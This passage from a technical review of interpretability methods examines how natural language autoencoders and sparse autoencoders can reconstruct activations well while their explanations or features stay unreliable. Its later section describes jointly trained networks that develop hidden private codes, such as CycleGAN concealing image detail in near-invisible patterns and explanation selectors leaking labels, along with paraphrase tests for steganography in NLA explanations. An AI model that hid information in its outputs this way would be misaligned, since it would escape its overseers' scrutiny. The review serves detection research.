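Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such facts contribute little to reconstruction, so longer training replaces them with details that contribute more. This fits the theory, but they didn't measure how much of the variance these facts account for. The mathematics result also needs some caution, because the judge checked only whether a technique was plausible, not whether the model had used it.

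They don't explain every weak result this way. Scores for bloggers' ages and for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat after the first 100 rounds, possibly because the activations contain little information about either. Other scores were still rising late in training, including the score for revealing a secret word that researchers had trained a model to withhold. In those cases, the reward seems to favour the right information, and the NLA needs more training to report it.

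Giving the verbalizer more activations doesn't remove the problem. In three of the four versions, the verbalizer received activations from 28 layers, but the reconstructor still had to recover only the layer-24 activation (or an average of layer-24 activations over several tokens). Bazzani and Mossing point out that the verbalizer may not report useful information from other layers if it doesn't help reconstruct that target.

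### Information that earns nothing

Some information earns no reward even if it concerns the largest directions. *Understanding Confabulation* derives this from how NLA training compares vectors. Training scales each activation to a vector $H$ of length 1, and in the released NLAs the reconstructor's guess $u$ also has length 1, so the squared distance between them is $2 - 2\,H\cdot u$.

Now let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer might write the text $z$. Given that text, the expected loss is $2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu(z)$. It is smallest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, which gives

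$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert.$$

The best possible loss therefore depends only on the length of the average. Information that rules out many activations but leaves the average unchanged does not lower that loss.

The study illustrates this with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. Saying "horizontal" rules out two of them, but right and left cancel, so their average is still zero. "Right or up" also rules out two, and it lowers the loss by more than two thirds.

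| Explanation | Information | Length of the average | Best expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

Letting the reconstructor choose the length of its guess doesn't help. The best guess is then the average, which gives an FVE of 0 for "horizontal" and 0.5 for "right or up". But a statement that scores 0 alone can improve the score when combined with another. If a text already includes "right or up", adding "horizontal" leaves only one possibility, and the loss falls from 0.59 to 0.

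Something similar could happen with ordinary claims. Suppose strong approval and strong disapproval are equally likely and push an activation equally far in opposite directions, while indifference leaves it in the middle. "The writer feels strongly about this" would then be true and informative but earn no reward. A verbalizer that guessed "approves" or "disapproves" at random whenever the writer felt strongly would also earn no reward, although half of those guesses would be false. The reward would therefore not favor the vague truth over the specific guess.

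So a good score guarantees a minimum amount of information, but a poor score doesn't show that there is little of it. The study shows that a different test can detect what squared error misses. It gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" rules out up, so the text helps after all. Let $\mathcal{E}_0$ and $\mathcal{E}_Z$ be the average errors in predicting the noise without and with the text, and let $\lambda$ now stand for the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. For ideal denoisers,

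$$\frac12\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_{\max}}\big[\mathcal{E}_0(\lambda)-\mathcal{E}_Z(\lambda)\big]\,d\lambda$$

equals the information, in nats, that the text and the noisy copy share at the lowest noise level, minus what they share at the highest. For the horizontal and vertical labels, this comes to about 0.69 nats, which is the whole bit. The study's own training method, Flow-NLA, uses a reward based on this idea. The study acknowledges that the reward still depends on how well the text helps to predict the activation, so it can encourage unsupported claims.

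### Equal scores, different codes

Researchers had already run into a related problem with variational autoencoders, whose codes are lists of numbers instead of texts. The usual training objective for these networks is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, wrote it as $-(D+R)$, where $D$ measures how poorly the decoder predicts the input from the code and $R$, the rate, is an upper limit on the information in that particular network's code. They showed that

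$$H_{\text{data}} - D \;\le\; I(X;Z) \;\le\; R,$$

where $X$ is the input, $Z$ the code and $H_{\text{data}}$ the total uncertainty about the input. If $D$ rises by one nat and $R$ falls by one nat, the ELBO stays the same. A network that stores a lot in its code can therefore score the same as one that stores nothing.

They first tested this on artificial data. Each data point came from a hidden biased coin (70% to 30%) plus noise, which left 0.5 nats of information about the coin. They trained the same kind of network in two ways, and both versions learned to reproduce the distribution of the data. The version trained on the ELBO kept 0.0002 nats in its code and mixed the coin's two outcomes together. The version trained to keep 0.5 nats kept 0.4999, and its codes formed two clusters containing about 70% and 30% of the data. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

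The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits. One network had an ELBO of −80.6 and a rate of 0.0004 nats. Given an 8, it produced a well-drawn 3, because its decoder had learned to draw digits without using the code. Another had an ELBO of −80.3 and a rate of 6.2 nats, and its code preserved the digit's identity and stroke thickness. Alemi and colleagues advised researchers to report rate and distortion separately.

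An NLA with a high FVE cannot fail in quite this way. FVE measures only distortion, and the reconstructor's only information about a particular activation comes from the explanation, so an empty explanation would have an FVE of zero. But explanations with different contents can have the same FVE. Suppose a writer's mood and the language they write in are unrelated, and each accounts for 10% of the variance. An NLA that reports only the mood then has the same FVE as one that reports only the language.

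Keeping the right amount of information also doesn't determine what the code's symbols stand for. In the coin experiment, the better network's codes formed two clusters, one for each side of the hidden coin, but nothing in the training determined which cluster stood for which side. Alemi and colleagues could identify the clusters because they had generated the data.

### Would a distance based on behaviour help?

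Engineers who compress sound for human listeners don't have to treat every error alike. The MP3 format uses a model of human hearing to decide what to discard. A language model's counterpart would be a distance based on what the model does. One could put the reconstruction in place of the original activation, let the model continue, and measure how much its predictions for the next token change:

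$$d(h,\hat h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid \hat h)\big).$$

This reverses the earlier result for the imaginary model that answers yes or no. Suppose the model is always certain of its answer, but gives both answers equal probability when the deciding direction is at its average. The reconstruction with an FVE of 0.99 then has a distortion of 1 bit, the same as with no explanation, while the one with an FVE of 0.01 has a distortion of zero. A text needs only 1 bit to reach zero distortion, but that bit must determine the answer.

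A measure of this kind would therefore discourage an NLA from omitting small features that matter to the model. But omitting a disposition that affects behaviour only in rare situations would barely change the average score, and omitting one that never affects behaviour in the test data would not change it at all. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a hidden aim. An explanation could also score perfectly by stating only that the next word will be "yes", without saying why.

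The words would be no more tied to their ordinary meanings than before. The score would still depend only on the round trip, so Denamganaï's proof still applies. Suppose an NLA wrote "The model is about to say no" before every yes, and "The model is about to say yes" before every no. It would have zero distortion if its reconstructor had learned to swap the two.

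## When can reconstruction recover the factors a model really uses?

A relabelling gives real distinctions the wrong names. A verbalizer that writes "cats" for dogs still distinguishes dogs from cats. But a code can also divide activations along lines that the target model does not use and still allow perfect reconstruction. Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability. They have proved that a good fit alone cannot recover the underlying factors, and that certain extra assumptions can make recovery possible.

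A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, write the condition as

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\implies\; \theta_1 = \theta_2,$$

where $P_\theta$ is the distribution of the data when the parameters are $\theta$. A coin with an unknown chance of heads meets this condition, because enough tosses reveal the chance. Their counterexample is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. No number of tosses will tell them apart.

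### Two factors and a 45-degree turn

Suppose that the formality of a text, $s_1$, and its anger, $s_2$, are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that a target model stores them as the two numbers of a two-dimensional activation. An autoencoder that reports formality and anger reconstructs the activation perfectly. So does one that turns the axes by 45 degrees and reports

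$$u_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

| Text | Formality $s_1$ | Anger $s_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

The decoder only has to reverse the rotation. For text A, $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2 = 2$ and $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2 = 1$, so both autoencoders have an FVE of 1.

We can't detect the turn from the statistics of the new factors either. Like formality and anger, they each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, which for Gaussian factors means they are independent. The probability density of the activations is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2}$, which depends only on distance from the centre, and turning the axes doesn't change distances (for text A, the squared factor values add up to 5 either way). The same holds for every other angle, so infinitely many pairs of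 factors fit the data equally well. Anyone who labelled $u_1$ "formality" would misread text C, which is informal but scores above average on $u_1$.

### Mixtures that bend

The activation in this example is a linear function of the factors. The problem gets much worse if the function can be any invertible one. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are then always infinitely many ways to explain the data by independent factors, and showed how to construct families of them.

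One such recipe, the Darmois construction, appears in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021). Applied to people's heights and weights, it could make the first factor a person's height percentile in the whole population, and the second their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. The two factors are independent, each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and together they determine the person's height and weight exactly. But starting with weight instead of height gives a different pair of factors with the same properties, and neither pair has to correspond to what determines people's size, such as their genes and diet.

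Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for disentanglement, the attempt to learn codes in which each number tracks one real factor. They showed that for any two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$. One way to build such a function is to stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes, and undo the stretching. A decoder that starts from $f(z)$ can then produce the same data as one that starts from $z$. A code that separates the factors of one cannot separate those of the other, and the data don't show which factors are real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised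 Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data might have enough structure for training to find the right factors anyway, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained 12,600 variational autoencoders, using six methods, six settings per method, seven image sets with known factors, and 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's random starting weights). The seed and the setting seemed to affect how well a model separated the factors more than the choice of method did. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other image sets.

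### What extra assumptions buy

If the factors are independent but not Gaussian, and the mixing is linear, we can tell the turned axes from the original ones by their statistics. Let formality and anger each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. After a 45-degree turn, $u_1$ is 1.41, 0 or −1.41, and $u_2$ is 0 whenever $u_1$ is not. The turned factors are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. Each is also closer to Gaussian. The average fourth power is 1 for the original factors, 2 for the turned ones and 3 for a Gaussian with the same variance. Independent component analysis finds the original factors by searching for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian.

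The turned code still has an FVE of 1 in this example. The assumption of independence rules it out, so only a method that uses that assumption benefits.

Sparsity works in a similar way. Suppose each text is either formal or angry but never both, with activations such as (3, 0) and (0, 3). The 45-degree code turns these into (2.12, −2.12) and (2.12, 2.12), so each text needs two non-zero numbers instead of one. A method that penalizes non-zero numbers will therefore select the original axes.

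An auxiliary variable is something observed alongside the data, such as a label or the time of recording. Suppose again that the factors are Gaussian, and that we know which texts are court judgments and which are emails. If formality has a variance of 1 in judgments but 4 in emails, while anger has a variance of 1 in both, the turned factors are uncorrelated in judgments but have a correlation of −0.6 in emails. Only the original axes give independent factors in both. If the variances of formality and anger had grown by the same ratio, the label would not have helped to identify those axes.

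*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) and *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) extend this idea to nonlinear mixtures. Their theorems require the factors to be independent given the auxiliary variable, and the factors' distributions to vary with it in enough different ways. Some of the theorems guarantee recovery only up to a linear transformation, as *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) notes. Those theorems can't rule out a 45-degree rotation of the factors without a further assumption.

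Two measurements of the same factors can also be enough if each measurement disturbs the factors separately, because only the real factors will match across the two. Interventions help because raising formality by 1 and leaving anger alone changes one of the original factors but both of the turned ones (by 0.71 and −0.71). However, it is hard to know that an intervention changed only one factor, and with a language model, researchers usually don't start with a list of the factors.

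| Added assumption | What has to be true | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Gaussian factors | The factors are independent and mix linearly | Order, sign and scale |
| Sparsity | Few factors are active at once, in varied combinations, and their directions are distinct | Order, and sign if strengths can be negative |
| Auxiliary variable | The distributions of the factors vary with it in enough ways | Order and a rescaling of each factor, or in some theorems any linear mixture |
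| Paired views | Each view disturbs every factor separately | Order and a rescaling of each factor |
| Interventions | Each one changes a single, separate factor | Order and scale |

### When is a sparse code unique?

Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity to identify the factors a model uses, but sparsity can fail to do this even when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose the dictionary contains three directions in a plane: right, up, and the diagonal between them. The activation (2, 1) is then 2 parts right and 1 part up, but it is also 1 part right and 1.41 parts diagonal. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, and both use two directions.

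In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses the whole dictionary can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different directions on a share of the inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have identical dictionaries but identify different features in the same text.

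They also prove a positive result. Two separately trained SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign, under four conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
- Directions that are active in any two inputs are close to perpendicular as a group, so that no combination of them nearly cancels out. (Right, up and diagonal fail this test, because right plus up minus 1.41 times the diagonal is zero.)
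- Features occur in varied combinations, and no two always occur together.
- The strengths of the active features vary freely.

The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. So reconstruction does matter here, but as one condition among four.

A theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a dictionary of $M$, and that all combinations of $K$ directions occur with freely varying strengths. Suppose also that the directions are distinct enough that each activation can be written as such a sum in only one way. Then no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ directions at a time. Any dictionary of $M$ directions that describes them exactly with at most $K$ at a time is the original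 in a different order, and one with fewer than $M$ directions must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them. For example, if a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk replaced "tree" and "sidewalk", describing a tree alone would require a second word to remove the sidewalk.

This seems to conflict with an example from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. Both reconstruct perfectly, and the sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature version.

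The two are compatible because the example violates the condition on strengths. If blue and square always have a strength of 1, one "blue square" direction can replace them. If blue can have a strength of 2 while square has a strength of 1, the sum points in a different direction and the single feature no longer fits. So whether sparsity recovers the simple features or their combinations depends on how the strengths vary inside a real model, which can't be determined from the reconstruction score.

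### Do two runs find the same features?

Researchers can't compare an SAE's features with a real model's true features, but they can retrain the SAE and check whether the same features come back. If two runs reconstruct equally well with different features, at least one has missed the true set, assuming there is only one.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder directions and by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features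 were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

At least one of the unshared features was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10, so an SAE can evidently miss an interpretable feature because of its random seed.

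How much SAEs vary with the random seed depends a good deal on their design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier reports of high agreement came from smaller SAEs with an older design, which penalizes the total strength of the features. They also found more overlap between seeds with that design than with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and discards the rest.

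Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the pessimists in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on a middle layer of GPT-2, and found that a feature of one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model and dictionary size were different and only decoder directions had to match here. Just over half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer.

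The stable features, those that kept reappearing, were also more important. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

The unstable features rarely came back individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time. They found features in the plane only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recoverable. Much as in the 45-degree turn, the data fix the plane but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues add that this effect may not explain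 every unstable feature in a real model.

Better reconstruction did not go with better agreement between runs:

| SAE design (average number of active features) | FVE | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older penalty design (62) | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK (32) | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK (64) | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK (80) | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
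| JumpReLU (93) | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Choosing among the first four by FVE would mean picking the one whose features depended most on the seed. The last row shows that this trade-off between FVE and stability isn't inevitable. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, matches the best TopK score with a third as many unstable features.

Nelson and colleagues tried to bring SAEs closer to the conditions of their theorem. They allowed negative strengths, penalized dictionaries whose active directions were too similar, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. On artificial data, these changes reduced the reconstruction error from 0.447 for a standard TopK SAE to 0.001, and raised the overlap between the features that two runs activated from 11% to 99.7%.

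On Pythia-160M, the same full design had the lowest error of the four that Nelson and colleagues compared, 0.148, but also the lowest overlap, 37.5%. The version that only allowed negative strengths had a higher error, 0.177, and an overlap of 63.1%. The pattern was similar for a vision model. They attribute this to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. That may be right, but the theorem guarantees agreement at zero error, far below 0.148, and it doesn't guarantee that every reduction in error will increase agreement.

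### Do larger dictionaries settle down?

A unique list of features should also stay the same when the dictionary size changes. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members don't break down into simpler ones. They tested SAEs of GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had.

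"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were atomic, meaning that they could not be broken into smaller ones, by training a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. A feature for Einstein broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper concluded that simply training larger SAEs was unlikely to produce a canonical set of features, and advised researchers to choose the size that suited their task.

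Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that, if true features exist and the data are well behaved, an SAE too small to hold them all will still find the most common ones. A larger SAE should then keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median share was 1%.

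They also address the observation that broad features split up as SAEs grow. As the dictionary grew, a feature for words beginning with "a" at first got worse while features for "ab" and "ap" appeared, but it recovered in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many features at a time as the largest. Splitting may therefore result from too strict a limit on how many features can be active at once.

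The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect small SAEs to be incomplete. The persistence of 70% of features is evidence for true features but not proof, because something about the data or the training method could also make the same directions reappear each time. Peng and colleagues note that their uniqueness theorem doesn't show that true features exist.

### Agreement on the wrong features

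When researchers generate the data themselves, they can check directly for the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four kinds reached an FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four had an FVE of about 0.71. TopK found 43% of the true features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

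TopK's top result here is surprising, since it depended more on the random seed than any other design did in real models. It also did badly on Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, where its two runs hardly agreed. One difference is that the true features in that data could have negative strengths, which TopK SAEs can't represent, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used only positive strengths. A design that recovers the true features under one set of assumptions can fail under another, and with a real model nobody knows which set applies.

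Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE does on real activations from the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B when it can hardly learn any directions. In one baseline, they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. In another, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
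|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random start leaves a feature's direction more freedom than it may seem to. But if the direction the feature ought to learn is perpendicular to that start, the direction it ends up with can't have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the right one, which is too low to count as a match in any of the studies of seeds. The soft-frozen SAEs therefore did nearly as well as trained ones with directions that would mostly fail those tests. With completely frozen directions the FVE fell to 0.58, so training does achieve something, but the standard tests are poor at showing what it achieves.

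Successfully steering a model with an SAE's features is weak evidence that those features are the model's own, though people often defend SAEs on this ground. In the editing test, a researcher gives the model's state for "Paris" some of the feature strengths for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. Trained SAEs do this fairly well, which is useful, but SAEs with completely random, frozen directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62.

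### A direction without a name

Even if all the conditions hold and an SAE finds exactly the directions in which a model stores its information, someone still has to work out what each direction represents. Similarly, independent component analysis can separate a recording of several voices, but someone has to listen to identify the speakers. The sign can also remain undetermined, so a direction recovered for approval might point towards disapproval. Finally, the theorems concern what activations contain, so they don't show that later layers use a factor.

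A description of an SAE feature usually has to let a language model predict which new texts will activate the feature. NLA training doesn't include this test.

These predictions are easy to get right for the wrong reasons. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 100 tokens would have a 99% chance of containing neither. The description "mentions of Socrates" would then pass because the sample had nothing to test it against, and so would almost any other description of something rare.

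Averaging over features can also hide the worst cases. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features that contributed most to the activation were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features out of thousands accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. So a feature that is important to the reconstruction can be one of the hardest to name.

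Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good descriptions show that a model has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and then used the descriptions to predict which tokens activated them. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models. Reconstruction quality was also similar. The scores dropped to about chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

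The descriptions may still be true. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word. "Active on the word *often*" may be true of the text, but a random network has learned nothing for it to reveal. Heap and colleagues did find that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

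Retraining the SAE makes it much easier to tell a random model from a trained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, although many of the features still earned high scores for their descriptions.

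## Do encoders and decoders trained together invent private codes?

Denamganaï proved that a verbalizer and a reconstructor could swap the meanings of their words without lowering their score, but the proof doesn't show that training ever leads them to do so. Researchers had already encountered this problem in machine translation, image generation and other fields, where messages let the receiver recover the right answer but didn't mean what they appeared to mean.

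### Earlier round trips

People who can't read a language have long tested translation software by translating a text into that language and back, then comparing the result with the original. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found that this comparison was a poor guide to the quality of the outward translation. The return translation may have caused the errors in a bad result, and the result can also look good when the outward translation is bad. For example, if the software doesn't know the word "carburettor", it may leave it in English in the French sentence. The word then comes back unchanged, so the round trip looks perfect even though the French is wrong.

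Nobody had trained the software to pass this test, so the code was an accident. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, traced much of the trouble to this kind of copying. When they prevented older statistical systems from copying, the round-trip score did reflect the quality of the outward translation. So a round trip can be a useful test if someone finds and blocks the shortcut.

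In image translation, the networks learned the shortcut themselves. CycleGAN turns one kind of picture into another without needing matched pairs of examples for training. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded them for producing realistic pictures and for recovering the original after a round trip. These rewards were meant to make each map show what was in the photograph.

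The reconstructed photographs contained details that weren't visible in the maps. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey in the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a normal map can't hold enough detail to recover the right one. The first network had stored the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, which the second network had learned to decode.

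Chu and colleagues made the pattern visible by increasing the contrast within small areas of the map. They also damaged the map slightly to test what the reconstruction depended on. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, which a viewer would not notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which affects the larger shapes that people see as the map, made little difference. Both networks contributed to the code, since as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make the second network produce a chosen photograph.

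A similar problem affected methods that explain a classifier's decision by pointing to the inputs that mattered. In some of these, a selector network picks a few inputs, such as pixels, and a predictor network guesses the label from them alone. Training rewards both networks for correct guesses. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that the selector can communicate the label through its choice of inputs. It could, for example, pick a pixel in the top left corner for every cat and one in the bottom right for every dog. The predictor could then always tell the label from the pixel's position, even if both pixels were blank.

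They exposed such codes by giving the selected inputs to another predictor, trained on random selections so that it couldn't learn the selector's patterns. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, proved that this check can still rank an explanation that encodes the label above one that doesn't. With a stricter test, they found that a language model's explanations of its sentiment labels encoded those labels even though the prompt was designed to prevent it.

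Agents that invent a language from scratch can settle on a private code. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a world of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object. The other had to find out two of its attributes by asking questions, and both received a reward if its final guess was right. With a vocabulary of 64 symbols each, the agents got nearly perfect rewards in training, but the answering agent largely ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. With this code, the agents succeeded only 25.6% of the time on objects they had not met in training.

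Kottur and colleagues then reduced the vocabulary to three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each value. The agents still didn't pair symbols with attributes and values this way, and the same symbol meant different things depending on the question and the round. Symbols acquired stable meanings only after the researchers cut the answering agent's vocabulary to four and removed its memory of earlier rounds.

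Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How Agents See Things*, examined the internal representations of agents that had learned to tell each other which of two pictures to choose. The agents' representations closely matched each other but didn't capture what kinds of object the pictures showed. The agents could even communicate successfully about pictures of random noise. Their success with pictures of dogs therefore did not show that a symbol meant "dog".

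### Rewording the explanation

An NLA could hide information in its choice of words, much as CycleGAN hid it in faint variations of brightness. If it did, rewording the explanation should damage the reconstruction, as JPEG compression damaged CycleGAN's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop didn't grow during training. They concluded there was little evidence of steganography (hiding information in a message that appears to be about something else).

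Two other changes did lower the FVE substantially, possibly more so late in training. One condensed the explanation into two or three sentences, and the other made it more coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that some loss is expected, since both changes remove information. This explains the summary result well, but the coherence result is harder to interpret. When two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the reconstructor might have been relying on false text. The contradictory claims might also have described two possible continuations represented in the target model, so that removing one removed something true. The FVE can't distinguish these possibilities.

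Dingeto ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is 0 if the reconstruction is no closer to its own activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words ("the", "of") | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
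| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The score persisted through changes that preserved the text's meaning, but disappeared once the content words were gone. This is strong evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. Dingeto concludes that the score mostly comes from the gist, meaning the overall subject and kind of text.

Before running the test, Denamganaï registered a prediction that rewording the explanations would substantially damage the reconstructions. A model from outside the NLA then reworded the explanations of 60 conversations. Denamganaï measured damage as the angle by which rewording moved a reconstruction, divided by the angle between that reconstruction and one from another conversation's explanation. The median was only 2.1%, so the prediction failed.

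Shuffling the words changed the reconstruction by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that whatever convention the two models share concerns word order. But a reader who knew no private code would also struggle with a shuffled explanation, because word order affects meaning in ordinary English, as in "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog".

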